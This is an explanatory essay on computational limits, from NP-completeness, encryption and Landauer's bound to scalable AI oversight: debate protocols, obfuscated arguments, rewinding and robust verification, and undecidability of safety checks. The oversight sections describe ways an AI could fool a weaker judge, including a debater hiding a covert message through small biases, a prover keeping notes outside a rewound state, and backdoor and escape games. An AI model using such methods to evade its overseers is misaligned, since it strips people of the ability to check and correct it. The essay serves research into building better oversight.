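Translating another NP problem into this form starts with the program that checks its solutions. The translation has a variable for every bit of the program's memory at every step, and conditions that require each step to follow from the one before and the final result to be "correct". Values that meet all the conditions describe a solution and the record of a successful check. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property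 are called NP-complete. Richard Karp's 1972 list of 21 such problems included job scheduling and packing a knapsack.

An engineer who recognises an NP-complete problem can stop looking for a method that is fast and exact on every input. Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook illustrates this with a cartoon in which an employee who can't find such a method tells the boss that a crowd of famous people can't either. A proof that a problem is NP-complete is weaker than a limit theorem, because nobody has proved P ≠ NP.

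Engineers nevertheless solve NP-complete problems every day. A chip company that wants to know whether two circuits can behave differently turns the question into a satisfiability problem, sometimes with millions of variables. Since the late 1990s, the best solvers have guessed a variable's value, worked out what that guess forces, and repeated this until they reach a contradiction. They then trace which guesses caused the contradiction and add a condition that forbids that combination. One such condition can rule out an enormous number of other combinations. People design chips in modules, which probably helps because a contradiction then tends to involve only a few variables, but nobody has a complete explanation of why these solvers do so well.

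SAT solvers can also fail on problems that look trivial. A person can tell by counting that 20 pigeons won't fit into 19 holes with at most one in each, but a standard solver may run for longer than anyone is willing to wait. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the kind of reasoning that underlies these solvers, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. His result is a true limit theorem, but it doesn't cover solvers that can also count. Random problems with about 4.27 three-part conditions per variable may also be too hard for a solver once they have a few hundred variables, although engineers rarely meet such problems in their work.

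### What AI has settled and what is still open

AI has overturned one famous belief about satisfiability, with no effect on the solvers people use. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held roughly that each extra variable must multiply the worst-case solving time by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. A day later, Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with an algorithm that also counts the solutions. For large enough problems, both algorithms are faster than any such factor would allow. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, while the visible universe has only about 2^266 atoms.

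So the limits that theorists derived from the hypothesis are no longer supported, but an engineer who had followed them would have made no mistake in practice.

Whether P equals NP is still open in early December 2026. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) takes the view that OpenAI's hundreds of October results brought an answer no closer. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the lower bound on computing the permanent, which establishes VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for arithmetic. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP, which had dropped from 97 to 95 percent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then rose to 96. A day later, after the proof that 9/4 is the best exponent for matrix multiplication, Aaronson wrote of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports a more cautious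 view from Varun Kanade of Oxford, who thinks P versus NP still needs new methods.

Converses like these have been so rare in computer science that experts hardly considered them. When the exponent 9/4 first appeared, Bill Gasarch expected that either someone would improve it or nobody would for a while, in which case it might be the right answer. "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be *proven optimal*," he wrote in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

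### Secrecy

Cryptographers need some problems to be hard to solve, but Shannon showed in 1949 that one kind of secrecy, called perfect secrecy, doesn't depend on such problems. A code has perfect secrecy if an eavesdropper who sees the coded message learns nothing about which message the sender chose, even with unlimited computing power.

The one-time pad achieves perfect secrecy. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message. Wherever the key has a 1, the sender flips the corresponding bit of the message. For example, the message 1011 with the key 0110 becomes 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 can't rule out any four-bit message, because every such message has a key that turns it into 1101, and all the keys are equally likely.

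The converse is another counting argument. A three-bit key has only eight possible values, so a given coded message can come from at most eight of the sixteen four-bit messages. The eavesdropper can rule out the rest, so the secrecy is not perfect. If every message of a given length is possible, perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message.

This makes perfect secrecy very inconvenient. An embassy that wants to send a gigabyte must first receive a gigabyte of key by courier, and may use it only once. In the 1940s Soviet agencies used some of their pads twice, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

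Modern encryption uses a key of perhaps 128 bits for any amount of data, so by Shannon's theorem it can't be perfectly secret. An eavesdropper could try all 2^128 keys, and for a long message only the right one would be likely to produce sensible text. At a billion billion keys per second, this would take more than ten trillion years. Cryptographers therefore dropped the assumption that attackers have unlimited computing power, and require only that no attacker with a realistic amount can learn anything useful.

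People had used codes with short keys for centuries before Shannon, so his theorem didn't give them the idea. The exact definition of security came later, and it did change what engineers built. RSA, a public-key system from 1977, lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key. In its original form, the same message always gave the same coded message, so an eavesdropper who suspected that the message was "yes" or "no" could encrypt both and compare. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined security as an eavesdropper's inability to tell which of two messages was encrypted. To meet that definition, public-key encryption has to include fresh randomness every time, as it now does.

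Short-key encryption of this kind is possible if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. If P equalled NP, there would be no one-way functions. But P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee them, because it concerns the hardest inputs, and a cryptographer needs nearly all randomly chosen inputs to be hard. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, so their existence is still an open question.

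For now, the evidence for such assumptions is that people have tried to break them and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI describe this as best practice in cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". In September 2026, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption, and within three months the two companies announced their discoveries.

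They have not published the methods, so outsiders have to guess what is affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. RSA might work as a stopgap. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves.

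The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The one-time pad is also safe, because Shannon's proof doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute. Engineers who rely on unproved assumptions need to be able to replace an algorithm quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls this agility the real measure of readiness.

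Even a proof that P equals NP might not be a disaster for encryption. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how large that difference can be.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must produce heat. Before the erasure, a memory cell may hold either a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it holds a 0 whatever it held before, so the cell's entropy has fallen. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which requires heat of at least

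kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit with a tiny glass bead that could sit in either of two hollows made by a laser. They erased the bit by pushing the bead into one particular hollow wherever it had started. The more slowly they did it, the closer the average heat came to Landauer's value.

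The bound is true, but chip designers have had little use for it. Switching a logic gate and its wiring in a modern chip takes very roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit. A whole calculation involves many gates. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can multiply or add 16-bit numbers about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ times a second, so each operation takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 150 million times the minimum.

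Engineers will run into other obstacles long before they reach Landauer's limit. At that energy, random thermal motion would flip a switch about half the time. By the same rough estimate, keeping the chance of an accidental flip to one in 10¹⁵ takes about 50 times as much energy. Like Carnot's ideal engine, a device also has to work very slowly to approach the limit.

The limit also applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing anything, by recording every step, copying out the answer and then running backwards to clear the record. This idea became important in the theory of quantum computing, where the basic operations have to be reversible. Designers of ordinary chips have saved energy mainly by lowering voltages, using numbers with fewer bits and moving data over shorter distances, none of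 which required Landauer's result.

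## Can a weaker judge check a stronger system?

A fast program can check a written solution to any problem in NP, but much of the work that people want from AI systems has no solution that can be checked this way. If a model labels a 300-page contract safe to sign, a manager could read all the reasons in its output and still not know whether to believe them. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how much more a judge can check by asking questions or hearing two sides. Their theorems are probably the closest thing oversight has to Shannon's bound, and researchers have been adapting them to AI since 2018.

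### Asking questions

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover, which may lie, tries to convince a judge that a claim is true. The judge can do only a modest amount of computing but may choose questions at random. In a good protocol, the judge accepts true claims from an honest prover and almost never accepts a false one, however clever the prover is.

Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to the judge, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The judge can hide the balls, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether they were swapped. A prover who sees two colours is always right. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and 20 correct guesses in a row happen about once in a million tries.

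Questioning a prover works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the program runs. PSPACE includes all of NP and, experts believe, far more. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of 40 moves. A written proof would need a reply to everything the opponent might do, and if the opponent has ten options on each of their 20 moves, there are 10^20 lines of play to cover.

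The method turns logic into arithmetic. Suppose the judge wants to know how many of the four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true, writing 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is the sum of the formula over the four combinations, which is 3. A dishonest prover claims that it is 4:

- The judge asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The right formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, and sends 2x + 1.
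- The judge picks a random number for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 21, and the right one gives 11. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false formula will rarely agree with the right one at a random point.
- The prover must now defend the claim that 10 + y − 10y adds up to 21 over y = 0 and y = 1. The judge asks for this formula in y, and the prover sends y + 10, whose values do add up to 21.
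- The judge picks a random number for y, say 7, and calculates x + y − xy at x = 10 and y = 7. The result is −53. The prover's formula gives 17, so the judge rejects the claim.

With 100 values instead of two, there are about 10^30 combinations, but the judge needs only 100 rounds and one calculation at the end. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found this method in 1989, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to all of PSPACE. Conversely, no protocol with one prover can let a fast judge check problems outside PSPACE, because a program with a modest amount of memory can work out the best strategy for any prover.

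### Two debaters and a million steps

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. For the 40-move game, the debaters can settle the question by playing it. One claims that the first player can force a win and plays as the first player, the other plays against it, and the judge looks at the final position. If both play perfectly, the debater with the correct answer wins.

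Debate also works for long calculations. Suppose a program runs for a million steps and prints yes or no. Alice claims it prints yes, and Bob claims it prints no. The judge asks each of them what the program's memory contains after step 500,000. If their answers differ, the dispute starts in the first half, and if they match, it starts in the second. The judge then asks about the middle of the disputed half, and so on. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The debaters agree about the memory before this step and disagree about it afterwards, so the judge carries out the step and sees who is right.

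If Alice is honest, everything she reports is true, including whatever she and Bob agree on, so the judge's check of the last step must support her. The judge carries out one step instead of a million. A debate about a program that runs for 2^100 steps would take only 100 rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debates between perfect players let a fast judge settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that the judge could settle by questioning one prover.

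"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. The judge was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89 percent of the time when two debaters took turns revealing them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

The theorem requires that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that at least one tells the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that two real AI models may differ in ability, and that training may not make either truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had acknowledged that their proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

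### Steps that need a human answer

Debate is worth using, even if it reaches no further than Shamir's method and needs an extra honest party, because some steps in the tasks people care about are human judgements. One step among hundreds of thousands might be to ask a lawyer whether a clause is misleading.

A debate can handle this, because the halving procedure works without examining how a step is carried out. If the dispute comes down to step 612,044, the judge asks the lawyer. The arithmetic method fails at its last stage, where the judge had to calculate "x or y" at x = 10 and y = 7. The judge could do that because there was a formula to evaluate. A lawyer can answer questions about actual clauses, which a computer encodes as 0s and 1s, but can't answer a question about a clause whose first digit is 10, because no such clause exists.

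An oracle is a source of answers that people can query but not inspect. A proof relativizes if it still works when everyone can consult an oracle, no matter which one. The halving argument relativizes, but Shamir's proof does not. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute thinks an interactive proof must relativize to be useful for AI safety.

People also give different answers to the same question on different days. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras allowed for this in doubly-efficient debate, which also replaces the unlimited debaters with ones that run in a realistic amount of time. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the protocol. Alice claims that a program which consults people would print yes with probability at least 2/3:

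- For each bit that the program writes, Alice estimates the probability that it is a 1.
- Alice and Bob produce a random number together, so that neither can control it, and use it with her estimate to set the bit.
- Bob may stop the debate at any bit and dispute the estimate. The judge then puts that one question to the oracle many times and compares the average answer with Alice's figure.
- If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the last bit as the program's output.

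The number of samples the judge needs depends on how sensitive the program is to the oracle's answers. A program is K-Lipschitz if a small change in the probabilities of those answers changes the probability of a yes by at most K times as much. To check whether Alice's estimate is wrong by at least 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up, the judge takes 192 d² log 100 samples. This number doesn't depend on the program's length, so in theory a judge could oversee a task of any size with a fixed number of samples for a given K. But even with K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers to a single question. Theorists rarely try to keep such constants small, and someone could probably reduce this one a great deal. As it stands, the protocol saves human effort only on tasks that would otherwise need tens of millions of judgements.

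### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people. Two of them argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who hadn't seen the background. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Barnes's team kept finding ways to cheat and changing the rules to stop them, until they found one they couldn't stop. The dishonest debater would make a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake, and neither debater knew where it was. When the honest debater objected, the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw could point to it.

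Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob knows from a quick test that it isn't, but the judge doesn't understand the test. Alice argues that the number has no factor up to its square root, because it has none in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't find the factors of such a large number, so he has to guess which one to dispute. They halve the range about 1,000 times, and Bob has to guess each time. When only one number is left, the judge divides by it, finds that it isn't a factor and rules for Alice.

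The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a dishonest Bob could make the same vague objection to a sound argument. Irving thinks the problem could affect any method in which AI systems help supervise AI systems, not only debate.

In doubly-efficient debate, the program under dispute is fixed beforehand and Bob can run it himself, so he can find the first false estimate. Fixing the program prevents Alice from bringing in a convoluted argument of her own, but it also restricts the protocol to tasks whose steps people can write down.

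Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025, gives Bob an easier job. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If one of 1,000 claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 99.9 percent chance of being true, and Alice cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong. If the claims were independent, there would be only a 37 percent chance that all 1,000 were true, so the judge has no reason to accept the argument.

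But Bob could also assign a probability of 99.9 percent to each of 1,000 true claims, and Alice could hardly prove an error of one part in a thousand. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that slightly different estimates would lead to the same conclusion. An argument based on several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but a long chain of reasoning that depends on every step cannot. Irving adds that Alice must be able to answer the smaller claims correctly. Without that condition, the arithmetic trick behind Shamir's theorem could produce plenty of "independent" evidence for almost any problem, but it would be evidence that no real system would have. When Alice's argument meets these conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one.

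There is little evidence about how often obfuscation would occur in practice. Irving considers the experiments since Barnes's too small or otherwise too weak to detect it, so the fact that they haven't reported it is little reason to think it is rare. After the 2025 protocol, he told 80,000 Hours that the field still had no good solution.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists three things that debate would need to give a system the right training target: good human input, a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible behaviours, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Irving's critics doubt that anyone will manage all this. In August 2026, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, at the ILIAD III conference (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current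 human institutions and any that closely resemble them. Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

### Doing without the second debater

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol with a single prover lets a judge efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. A judge therefore can't, in general, replace an honest debater with questions alone.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a prover must ask an oracle 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, and report whether the number of yeses is even. A dishonest prover picks one question at random, pretends its answer was the opposite, and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest prover would if that were true. The judge can't detect the lie without asking the oracle that question, so a judge who asks 100 of the questions will catch the lie 10 percent of the time. A judge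 who always accepts an honest prover, and accepts a lie at most a third of the time, has to ask at least 667. With a second debater, the judge would need to ask only one question, because the honest debater would name the one whose answer was changed.

This is a converse in the strict sense, and one of the best candidates for a limit theorem about oversight. It bounds the number of human judgements for every protocol in which one prover answers a judge's questions. RESI responds to such results by restating the problem, and Yael Tauman Kalai, who works at RESI and MIT, has done so twice in 2026 with different colleagues.

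Chen and colleagues restrict the class of tasks. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, computing whether most of 1,000 reviewers liked a film is robust unless the vote was close. Computing whether the number who liked it is even is as far from robust as a task can be, because changing any one answer changes the output.

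For a robust task, the prover writes down an answer to every oracle query in the computation and proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. With the answers written down, the proof no longer involves the oracle, so classical methods work. The judge then checks some of the answers at random. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. When ε is 1 percent, 460 random checks will find at least one wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, however long the list is. Nobody needs to know where the errors are, so obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest prover.

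The coin-toss argument still applies in a weaker form. A prover who changes a few percent of the answers will escape a judge who asks only a handful of questions. To catch a prover who changes a fraction ε of the answers, the judge needs to ask about 1/ε questions. For robust tasks, the minimum number of questions required (the converse) is therefore close to the number known to be enough (achievability).

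The prover must not be able to change the list after learning which answers the judge will check. Chen and colleagues prevent this either by requiring the prover to send checksums in advance or by using cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the judge's control of the computer that runs the AI system. The judge saves the system's state, asks about one answer, then restores the saved state and asks about another. The system doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it can't fit its answers to them.

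The table shows how the protocols differ in the resources they need. Here n is the length of the input and d is the number of layers of questions. Questions in one layer may depend on answers from earlier layers. The figures omit constants and slowly growing factors.

| Protocol | Tasks | Provers it is secure against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | Robust | Any | d/ε |
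| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | Robust | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, polynomial oracle | Any | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1 |
| Guan and colleagues | Robust | Any that the judge can rewind | 1/ε |

With checksums, the judge's work also grows with the size of the computation. In the second and fourth protocols, the judge needs time of about n + 1/ε, not counting the time to read the output or, in Guan and colleagues' protocol, to prepare once for each kind of task. The polynomial oracle can supply the missing values, such as the one at x = 10 and y = 7. There is a standard way to extend a database to supply such values, but no one knows how to do the same for a lawyer.

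Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations that queried a digit-recognising program between 256 and 67 million times. At every size, the judge queried the program a median of about 76 times, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. The protocol was faster than running the computation directly only above about seven million queries. For the largest computation, the judge took an eighth of the time, not counting preparation. The computations were designed to be robust, and the judge queried a small program rather than a person.

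The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes anywhere the judge doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to an outside server or send a message could keep notes that way, so the judge would have to block its outside access during questioning.

Robustness seems to me a bigger restriction than it first appears. Chen and colleagues defend it by arguing that people make mistakes, so a verdict that depends on one person's answer doesn't mean much. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But one of their own examples is a long contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one clause in 1,000 is harmful, a single false answer turns "unsafe" into "safe". Asking five people about each clause doesn't change this much, because a prover who falsifies three answers out of 5,000 can still hide the harmful clause. The judge would again have to check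 most of the clauses. A robust protocol can catch a contract with 50 bad clauses, but a program with one back door looks much more like the problem of counting yeses. The stability assumption in prover-estimator debate rules out similar cases. In such cases, an opponent who can find the bad clause would still help the judge most.

All these theorems also assume an exact description of how human answers combine into a verdict. For a question like "is this contract safe?", someone would first have to write that description.

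### Checking work on secret data

Sometimes the judge isn't allowed to see everything. For example, a company may want to convince a partner that a new drug molecule passes its safety tests without revealing the molecule's structure. Zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cryptography, convince a judge that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no such method works for every task that consults an oracle, even if the judge does far more work than the task itself took.

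The hard case is a table of random 0s and 1s with m columns and 2^m rows. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, with 0 meaning a pass. The prover claims that some row contains only 0s. About 37 percent of such tables have no such row, but a dishonest prover can still pick any row, pretend that it is all 0s and behave just as an honest prover would. The judge can discover the lie only by looking up an entry in that row, so a judge who reliably catches liars must usually look at the row the prover has picked. Since an honest prover behaves the same way, the judge must usually look at the honest prover's row too, and that row is the secret. In the drug example, the partner can't ask the laboratory to test the molecule without sending it the molecule.

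Chiesa and colleagues proved the same for debate. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the honest debater knows it, the opponent and the judge can work it out from a debate in which everyone followed the rules.

The way around this is for the oracle to sign its answers with a digital signature that nobody can forge. The prover can then use cryptography to prove that it holds signed passes for every test without revealing the molecule. This works for every task and every oracle, provided that people can trust the signer and that certain standard cryptographic functions are secure. It also avoids the barrier of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan without a second debater or a robust task, because the judge can check any number of signed answers quickly. However, the signer must have answered every question. That may be acceptable for a database or an automatic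 laboratory, but a lawyer would have to judge all 1,000 clauses, which is the work that oversight protocols were meant to save.

### Honest debates with hidden purposes, and judges who slip

Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can influence the judge in other ways. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater usually has many ways to win, and can choose true statements that also serve another purpose. In their model, which uses doubly-efficient debate, a debater called Alice wants both to win and to convey a hidden message, such as whether the judge should trust a certain supplier.

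Alice can send the message by using the error that the protocol tolerates. With K = 1, the judge overlooks errors of less than about 0.17 percentage points in her estimates. Suppose many steps are really fifty-fifty, and Alice reports 50.1 percent if the message is yes and 49.9 percent if it is no. The bits that follow look random, and each carries about three millionths of a bit of information about the message. But the information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. After a million such rounds, someone who counted the 1s could read the message with 98 percent accuracy.

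As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob check whether Alice's estimates are biased in the same direction over many rounds. This limits how long she can keep up a bias, but gives the judge extra work. It doesn't stop her from hiding a message in other ways, and a real debater arguing in ordinary language has far more freedom than Alice has with her probabilities.

The theorems on debate and on single provers also take the oracle's answers as the definition of what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead consider a person who checks an AI system's claim and sometimes gets a check wrong. Suppose a conference organiser is checking a schedule for clashes. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one, a random check finds the problem with probability 1/50, so the organiser needs many checks to be confident.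 But one mistaken "fail" is enough to reject a good schedule. Someone who does each check correctly 98 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of completing 20 checks without a mistake, but only a 13 percent chance of completing 100. Zhang and colleagues work out when some number of checks keeps the risks of accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one both low enough. There may be no such number if the judge is tired or inexpert.

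Several small checks can be easier to do well than a single large one, but not always. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each participant saw only one step of an argument. The participants' judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Debate has had better results. In several studies, human and AI judges were more accurate when they heard two sides than when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

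### Measuring how far a weaker overseer can reach

None of the theorems gives the chance that one particular AI model will succeed in overseeing another. Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark tried to measure it in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If one player's rating is g points below another's, the weaker player's expected score is

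1/(1 + 10^(g/400))

A gap of 400 points gives 9 percent.

Each model had a rating for general ability and separate ratings for how well it attacked and defended in each game. The researchers expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while it was too weak to play sensibly, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once it had mastered the game. They first tested this pattern on a version of Nim, then fitted it to four games that resemble oversight. In Mafia, players try to identify a hidden traitor. In Debate, the stronger model argues for a wrong answer and the weaker one for the right answer. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a weakness that the stronger model has hidden in a program. Wargames simulates an AI system's attempt to escape control.

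Engels and colleagues then considered chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. With 400 points of general ability between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
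| Wargames | 9.4% |

Oversight was even less likely to succeed when the gap between the judge and the system was larger. Adding links to a chain of oversight makes each gap smaller, but each link can also fail, so more links don't always help.

The theory predicts this difference between Debate and Backdoor Code. The weaker debater is arguing for the truth and can appeal to a judge, whereas the overseer in Backdoor Code has to find one flaw in a long program without help. But even in Debate, the overseer lost almost half the time at this gap, which is too often for a company's only safeguard.

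These curves record how models from early 2025 performed in a few game designs, much as the monthly reports on Cornish engines recorded how those engines performed. Unlike Carnot's theorem or a converse, they don't rule out better results from a different protocol or from specially trained overseers.

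## Is there a general test for whether a system is safe?

A debate judge decides about one answer, but a company that is about to release an AI system would like to know about everything the system will ever do. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a program never harms anyone, because this is a property of what the program does, and some programs have it while others lack it.

### Harm and halting

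*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the argument to superintelligent machines. It proves that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input would hurt people. The proof works like the earlier one about passwords, with a harmful action in place of printing the password.

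This proof is correct, but Alfonseca and colleagues also draw a conclusion about a single machine. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act the rest of the time, so simply blocking everything doesn't count. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program, and conclude that nobody could contain it.

The conclusion needs a stronger assumption, because a machine that can simulate any program doesn't necessarily run whatever program it is given and then do harm. Its code might contain no instruction that operates anything dangerous, and a checker could verify this by reading the code. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar leap from Gödel's and Turing's theorems to the claim that any sufficiently powerful AI model will be unpredictable. Even Yampolskiy, who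 doubts that people could control a superintelligence, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

Whether one program is safe on one input is always decidable, because the answer is either yes or no, and a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives it. Knowing which of the two is right takes a proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any fixed and consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some safe programs that nobody can prove safe from those axioms. But nobody has shown that a useful AI system must be one of them.

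The argument does apply to a single system if that system will run any code a user sends it. Deciding which inputs make it do harm is then as hard as deciding which programs do harm. AI agents write and run code all the time, so someone has to decide which programs they may run.

### Two rulebooks for a gatekeeper

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who decides from the code whether each may run. A program must never open the safe. It must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives, and it must eventually answer every customer. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Pérez-Acle proved how much the best possible rulebooks could confirm:

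| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Keep the secret | No | No |
| Answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but it can take about T steps |

If a program must never open the safe, observation can reveal a violation but can't confirm compliance, because the program might open the safe at the next step. Likewise, no finite record can show that a program will answer every future customer, or that a customer who is still waiting will wait forever. In general, evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if some finite record guarantees compliance whatever the program does next. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing rules of this kind where possible, such as "publish a signed statement before acting", because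 a program that has done this can't undo it later.

Some of the programs that a correct rulebook misses are easy to understand. One searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and Pérez-Acle describes it as an open problem. No correct rulebook can certify this program unless someone proves the conjecture.

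Pérez-Acle also shows how to write, for any correct rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. Certifying the program would therefore be a mistake. A correct rulebook never certifies it, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. In four working examples, the program was only about 940 characters longer than the checker that missed it.

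But the gatekeeper can reject a program without proving it unsafe. It only needs a list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must reject. Linux has a checker that works this way, rejecting any program it can't show to be safe. Even an AI system that wrote programs to exploit such a gatekeeper couldn't get a forbidden one through. However, the gatekeeper also rejects some harmless programs, and the theorem doesn't show how many of those would have been useful.

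Programs that defeat a simple test seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for 8 steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. In the test for secrecy, up to 0.37 percent of the compliant programs failed however long the test ran, because they published the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two memos. However, random programs are a poor guide to the code AI systems write, especially if training rewards those systems for getting past a test.

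### Building a system that can be checked

Developers don't have to check arbitrary programs, because they choose what to build. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

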